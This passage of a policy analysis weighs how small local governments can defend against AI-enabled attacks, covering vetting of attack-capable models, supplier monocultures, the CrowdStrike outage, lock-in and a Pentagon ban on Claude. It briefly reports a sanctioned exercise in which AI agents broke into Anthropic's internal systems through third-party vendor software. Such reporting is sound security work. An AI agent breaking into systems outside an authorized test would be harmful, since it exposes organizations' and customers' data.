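Those who want tight vetting reply that a few months matter when so many systems are unpatched, and that every new user gives attackers another way to get access to a model. Suppose all 90,000 local governments had accounts for a model with strong attack skills, and criminals stole 1% of the logins each year. That would be 900 stolen accounts a year. If 50 vetted service providers held the accounts instead, the same rate would mean one theft every two years on average. The developer could detect and close many stolen accounts, but an attacker using an AI agent may need only hours to break in.

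The PHP case also supports this side. According to Sanabria, Calif and a second security firm, Trail of Bits, had working attacks and kept them private. Sanabria thought none of the public versions worked. Careless researchers with the same skills could have exposed millions of websites before the fix was ready.

Much of the disagreement is about how long the lead lasts. Vetting delays defenders and hardly slows attackers if open models catch up within weeks, but strict vetting could prevent a lot of harm if the lead lasts a year and somebody uses that time to install fixes. A seven-month lead is long enough to make vetting worthwhile for the most dangerous models, if approval takes days rather than months.

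Small public bodies have less at stake in this dispute than researchers and security firms do. A town with one technician would gain little from unrestricted access to a model that can write attacks, and its login would be among the easiest to steal. It needs its service provider to pass the vetting. If a program is strict about towns and also slow to approve the small regional firms that serve them, those towns would have neither the model nor help from a firm that can use it.

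## What happens when thousands of small bodies depend on one supplier or one funder?

If 50 vetted firms used the strongest models on behalf of 90,000 local governments, each firm would protect 1,800 on average, and one bad mistake could hurt them all. Depending on a single supplier or funder exposes small public bodies to four dangers. A technical failure can stop every customer's computers at once. Criminals who break into the supplier may get its customers' secrets. A supplier that is hard to leave can raise its prices. And a funder can stop paying, or a government can ban the supplier, for reasons unrelated to the towns.

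### The argument about monoculture

Security specialists call a large number of computers running the same software a monoculture, after fields planted with one crop, which a single disease can wipe out. In 2003, Dan Geer and six colleagues warned that Microsoft's Windows was so dominant that an attacker who found one flaw in it could use it almost everywhere. Senators Ron Wyden and Eric Schmitt made the same argument in 2024, when they criticized the Defense Department for relying more heavily on Microsoft instead of buying from several vendors, according to ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom. Microsoft replied that using its products does not put customers at greater risk.

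The usual answer to the monoculture argument is that small bodies are worse defended on their own. Buying separately also doesn't make them diverse. The hackers who reached the water station near Aliquippa found at least eleven American targets with the same controller, though those targets had no security supplier in common. Towns that defend themselves already run the same operating systems and use controllers from the same few makers, so they have much of the risk of a monoculture without an expert team to watch over their systems.

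### A thousand towns and one supplier

Suppose 1,000 towns defend themselves separately, and each has a 5% chance of a breach in any year. On average, 50 are breached each year. If they share a good supplier, each town's own chance falls to 2%, but there is also a 1% chance each year that the supplier fails and all 1,000 are breached at once.

| | Separate defenses | One supplier | Two suppliers with 500 towns each |
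|---|---|---|---|
| Average breaches a year | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Breaches in an ordinary year | About 50 | About 20 | About 20 |
| Chance that a supplier fails | None | 1% | 2% |
| Towns hit if one supplier fails | None | 1,000 | About 510 |
| Chance that all 1,000 towns fail together | Practically none | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

The shared supplier prevents 20 breaches a year on average, but it has a nearly 10% chance of failing at least once in a decade. A funder who cares only about the average should still choose it as long as its yearly chance of failure stays below about 3%.

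That threshold is hard to use because nobody can measure such a small chance well. A supplier with a 3% chance of failing each year has a 74% chance of getting through ten years without a failure, so a clean record is weak evidence that a supplier is safe enough.

A thousand breaches in one week do more harm than a thousand spread over many years, because towns that fail together compete for the same contractors and neighbors can't lend each other staff. The average also leaves out this difference. With a 1% chance of failure, the shared supplier remains the better choice as long as a breach in a mass failure does less than about three times as much harm to a town as an isolated breach. That harm depends largely on what went wrong at the supplier.

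### A faulty update

The largest technical failure of this kind came from a security product. On July 19, 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to millions of Windows computers at once, and those that installed it crashed. TechTarget's *Explaining the largest IT outage in history and what's next* traces the failure to a flaw in the program meant to check such updates. CrowdStrike withdrew the update, but too late for computers that had already installed it.

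Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that CrowdStrike's update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Muffett's blog post about the statement, which has the same title, points out that the Internet Worm of 1988 disabled up to 10% of the machines then online. The CrowdStrike outage did so much damage because many of the company's customers run critical services. Communications of the ACM reports that 911 call centers lost service for several hours.

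*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on American hospitals. The team was already scanning hospitals' internet addresses every few hours to look for ransomware attacks, so it could compare the day of the outage with the two weeks before. It found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%). Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 had a direct connection to patients, such as access to health records or fetal monitoring. About 58% of hospital services returned within six hours, and about 8% were out for more than 48 hours. The method can't prove that CrowdStrike caused every disruption. All the hospitals also used the same brand of records system, so the small public hospitals in this report may have fared differently.

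Repairs were slow because someone had to go to each computer. The example utility has 25 office computers, so at perhaps half an hour each, the work would take 12.5 hours. Its technician could finish in two days by doing nothing else, but a county with thousands of computers would need many more people. New York offers its counties the same company's software, so one bad update could reach many of them.

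Even so, a faulty update usually does less harm than a successful attack. According to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, hospitals that have to switch to emergency procedures after an attack stay on them for more than 24 days on average. Suppose a town also loses 24 days of normal work to a breach, and one day to a faulty update. In an ordinary year, the shared supplier prevents 30 breaches, which saves the towns 720 days. If a faulty update stopped all 1,000 towns, they would lose 1,000 days, so they could suffer one every two years and still be better off with the supplier.

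### A break-in at the supplier

Criminals who break into a supplier could do far more harm than a bad update, depending on what they reach. In October 2026, the startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral was testing Anthropic under a program that invites outside researchers to look for weaknesses. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through other companies' software for sales, human resources and IT. Nobody has publicly named those vendors or the flaws.

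| Reached | Not reached, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Meeting transcripts | Customers' conversations with Claude |
| Salaries and job offers | Claude's responses |
| Internal messages, including some about advanced models | Source code |
| Some customers' and partners' contact details, and basic account records | Model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model |

The item about contact details comes from 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Washington Post's. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the Post Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it cut off access the same day, and that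 it had no evidence of other intruders.

The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of not disclosing all its activity. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, reviewed the draft report at the Post's request and thought the problems were real. He also thought that Anthropic could have managed its outside vendors better, but that every company struggles with this.

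No town appears to have suffered from the intrusion, but it breached business systems, where a careless supplier might keep a town's secrets. A support engineer could paste a utility's unfixed flaws into a chat message, or describe them in a meeting that software transcribes. A supplier serving 1,000 towns, with 40 flaws recorded for each, could hold a list of 40,000 ways to break in. Criminals could also use stolen contact details to pose as the supplier and ask a town's only technician to install malicious software.

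In an earlier breach, in 2023, Chinese hackers got into Microsoft's cloud email service and read the mail of more than 500 people at 22 customer organizations, according to an opinion article in CyberScoop. A federal review board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". If companies as large as Microsoft and Anthropic have such gaps, a regional firm that monitors a few hundred towns probably has them too, and may take longer to notice an intruder.

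### After the free year

Like many of the programs for small bodies, the best-documented case of lock-in began with a request for help against hackers, when the Biden administration asked technology companies in 2021 to strengthen the government's defenses. Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services. It also gave federal agencies its advanced security tools free for up to a year and sent consultants to install them.

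The tools came with the G5 license, which retails for nearly 60% more than the G3 license many federal employees had. Agencies had resisted the upgrade for years because of the cost. Former salespeople told ProPublica that every Defense Department customer that took the offer, including all the military branches, began paying for G5 when its agreement came up for renewal in 2022 and 2023. They also said they advised agencies to save money by dropping competitors' products, which left fewer alternatives at renewal.

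Microsoft says it acted at the administration's urgent request, had no guarantee that anyone would buy, and left agencies free to choose other vendors. The department says it tested several vendors' products, and its technology chief at the time said it bought the tools because "we knew it worked". Renewals alone don't show whether customers were trapped, since satisfied customers also renew. But several former employees said the purpose of the offer was to win renewals, and managers had asked for forecasts of how many customers would eventually pay. Most of the former employees spoke anonymously, and one who gave his name now works for a competitor.

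The consultants are the part of this case most relevant to small towns. Earlier in 2021, Microsoft had offered a free trial of one security tool without consultants to install it, and fewer agencies used it than the company expected. Consultants solved that problem, but their work also made the products hard to remove. Small public bodies need this hands-on help and should take it, but somebody has to agree on the later price before the consultants arrive.

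Suppose the example utility gets monitoring free for a year and then has to pay $3,000 a year. A competitor charges $2,000, but switching would take 60 hours of a contractor's time, or $6,000. The utility would need six years to recover that cost, so it stays. If the first supplier had agreed in advance to hand over the utility's records and settings, and the switch took only ten hours, the utility would recover the cost in one year. The supplier would then have a reason to lower its price.

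AI companies have since made similar offers to federal agencies. In 2025, an agency could get ChatGPT for $1 and Google's Gemini for 47 cents, according to a later ProPublica article that warns agencies to be wary of freebies. The General Services Administration also warns that AI costs can grow quickly and advises agencies to set usage limits. A town that relies on donated credits every day will face the same problem when the credits run out.

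### When a government bans the supplier

A town can also lose a supplier because of a dispute it has no part in. Anthropic's contracts barred the US military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses", and it refused. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth formally declared on March 3 that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

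California did the opposite in June and agreed to buy Claude at half price. The state's technology director said the federal label "just didn't come up" in the negotiations, according to The Next Web's *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price* (2026).

Two courts have since ruled differently, on separate legal grounds. On August 28, a federal judge in California ruled that one version of the label was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the parallel label, which rests on a 2018 procurement law. The majority found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to keep it from doing national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain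 risk*). The Pentagon may therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and forbid its use in defense work.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on November 20, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed several similar rulings since 2018. As of early December, the court does not appear to have decided, so the label remains in force.

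The label doesn't stop a town from buying Claude. In October, another part of the federal government extended its Claude discount to towns. But a security firm that works for both the Pentagon and small towns may drop Claude for all its customers rather than run two systems. If the federal government banned a supplier from every program it funds and gave towns the same 180 days to switch, the technician in the example would have about 130 spare hours in that time. If replacing the supplier took 60 hours, that would use almost half of them.

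A funder can cause the same disruption without banning anyone, as most of MS-ISAC's members found when it lost its federal money.

### How the four ways of paying compare

The ratings below are judgments. They assume that nobody has added special safeguards.

| Way of paying | Technical failure | Breach of the supplier | Lock-in | Withdrawal or ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation: free tools from AI companies | Medium, since several companies would have to supply them | High, because towns would give their data to the companies | High | Low while the law stands |
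| Obligation: levy paid into a fund | Depends on what the fund buys | Depends on what the fund buys | Low if the fund invites new bids regularly | Low, though a court or Congress could end it |
| Subsidized managed services | High if one firm serves a whole state | High, because the firm has access to many networks | High | High for pilots and donations, medium for state contracts |
| Tools run by government | Low for scanning, medium for blocking malicious sites | Medium, because of the central list of flaws | Low, since most tools need little installation | High, because budgets and policies change |
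| Cooperatives | Low for alerts, high for shared monitoring | Medium | Medium | Low if dues pay for most of it, high if one grant does |

The managed service does worst here, although it had the best chance of shortening the time that towns stay exposed. The same access that lets a firm install fixes on a thousand networks also lets it break them, and towns that have handed over their security work find it hard to take back. Government scanning does less, so it is much safer to depend on.

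Two security firms look like separate suppliers, but if both use the same AI model, one outage or ban could stop both at once. A funder comparing bids should ask which models and monitoring software each firm uses.

### What a town can do alone

A town can prepare to work without its suppliers, and it doesn't need anyone's permission. Braham's crews restored their plant from a backup in about 90 minutes. The 72-hour drill that Noyes suggests would cost $7,200 if one extra person had to be on duty throughout at $100 an hour. That is a lot for the example utility, but a one-day drill would cost $2,400 and would probably reveal most of the same problems. Manual operation protects a town from all the technical dangers, whether a supplier has failed, a criminal has broken in or a government has banned the software.

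The technician should also keep a copy of the equipment inventory, the network settings and the supplier's latest list of flaws. This takes a few hours a year and makes it much easier to change suppliers. The copy would be valuable to a thief, so it should be on paper or on a drive that stays disconnected.

A town can set a spending limit on its AI account, turn off automatic renewal and mark the end of the free period on a calendar. It can also keep a supplier out of systems where it isn't needed. A monitoring firm, for example, rarely needs to be able to stop a pump. If the firm can only read the plant's data, neither its mistakes nor an intruder in its systems can shut off the water through that connection.

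### What takes a joint buyer

The remaining safeguards require a supplier to change its product or its contract, which it is unlikely to do for a customer that pays $1,800 a year. A state, a cooperative or a large group of towns is more likely to get those changes.

**Staged updates** go to a few computers first, and the supplier waits to see whether those keep working before updating the rest. If a bad update crashed all 25,000 computers in a thousand towns with 25 each, and each took half an hour to repair, the work would cost $1.25 million at the contractor's rate. If the supplier had started with 1% of them, it would cost $12,500. But the other 99% would get new protection later, and some AI-assisted attackers need less than three hours to gain control of a network. For urgent updates, the first stage should last perhaps an hour. That would have been long enough to catch CrowdStrike's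 error, since the computers crashed as soon as they installed the update, but it wouldn't catch a fault that took days to appear.

The joint buyer should split the towns evenly between two suppliers, because paying both to watch the same town would double the bill. A second round-the-clock team of analysts would cost about $600,000 a year, or $600 for each of the 1,000 towns, unless the second firm already had a team for other customers.

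A second supplier doesn't reduce the average number of breaches, so it is worth the extra money only if breaches do more harm when many happen at once. Suppose the state has enough emergency crews to help 500 towns at once, and any town that has to wait suffers four times as much harm. The average harm per year then equals 45 ordinary breaches with one supplier and 31 with two. If the crews can help only 100 towns at once, the figures are 57 and 54, so a second supplier makes little difference. The towns would suffer less harm, equal to 50 breaches, if they defended themselves separately. In that case, the state should hire more crews before it hires a second supplier.

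**Portable logs and exit terms.** The contract should require the supplier to hand over logs and settings in a format that competitors can read, help with the move, and then delete its own copies. It should also fix the price after any free period and require a year's notice before the service ends. The supplier will probably charge more for these terms or offer a shorter free trial. If they added 5% to a $3,000 annual price, a town would pay an extra $150 a year. Switching suppliers would take 50 fewer hours, and that saving would cover the extra cost even if the town switched only once in 30 years.

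The federal government's joint purchasing shows some of what a large buyer can get. Under an agreement the General Services Administration (GSA) negotiated with Microsoft, agencies pay one discounted price for cloud services, and some discounts last up to 36 months, according to Quartz's *Microsoft joins Google in offering billions in cloud discounts*. The agreement also waives some fees for moving data out of Microsoft's cloud, BTW Media reports. A small town could hardly have negotiated these terms. But GSA also accepted up to 12 free months of Microsoft's AI assistant for agencies with the G5 license, so even a powerful buyer can agree to another free trial that favors the supplier's most expensive product.

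**Multi-year funding.** A law that funds five years of service protects towns from a sudden budget cut, but a five-year contract with one supplier would leave them with old technology and unable to switch. The funder should promise the money for five years and renew the supplier's contract each year. Where legislators can't make that promise, a reserve can give towns time to adjust. A reserve that covers six months of monitoring, including the network sensor and MS-ISAC membership, would cost about $8,400 for the example utility and $8.4 million for 1,000 like it. The funder would have to set this money aside only once, but couldn't spend it on repairs.

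Towns also come to depend on a joint buyer, as Kentucky's villages did before the state left MS-ISAC. A contract can reduce this danger by letting each town keep the service at the group price for a year after the state leaves. The supplier has little reason to object, because it would keep customers it would otherwise lose.
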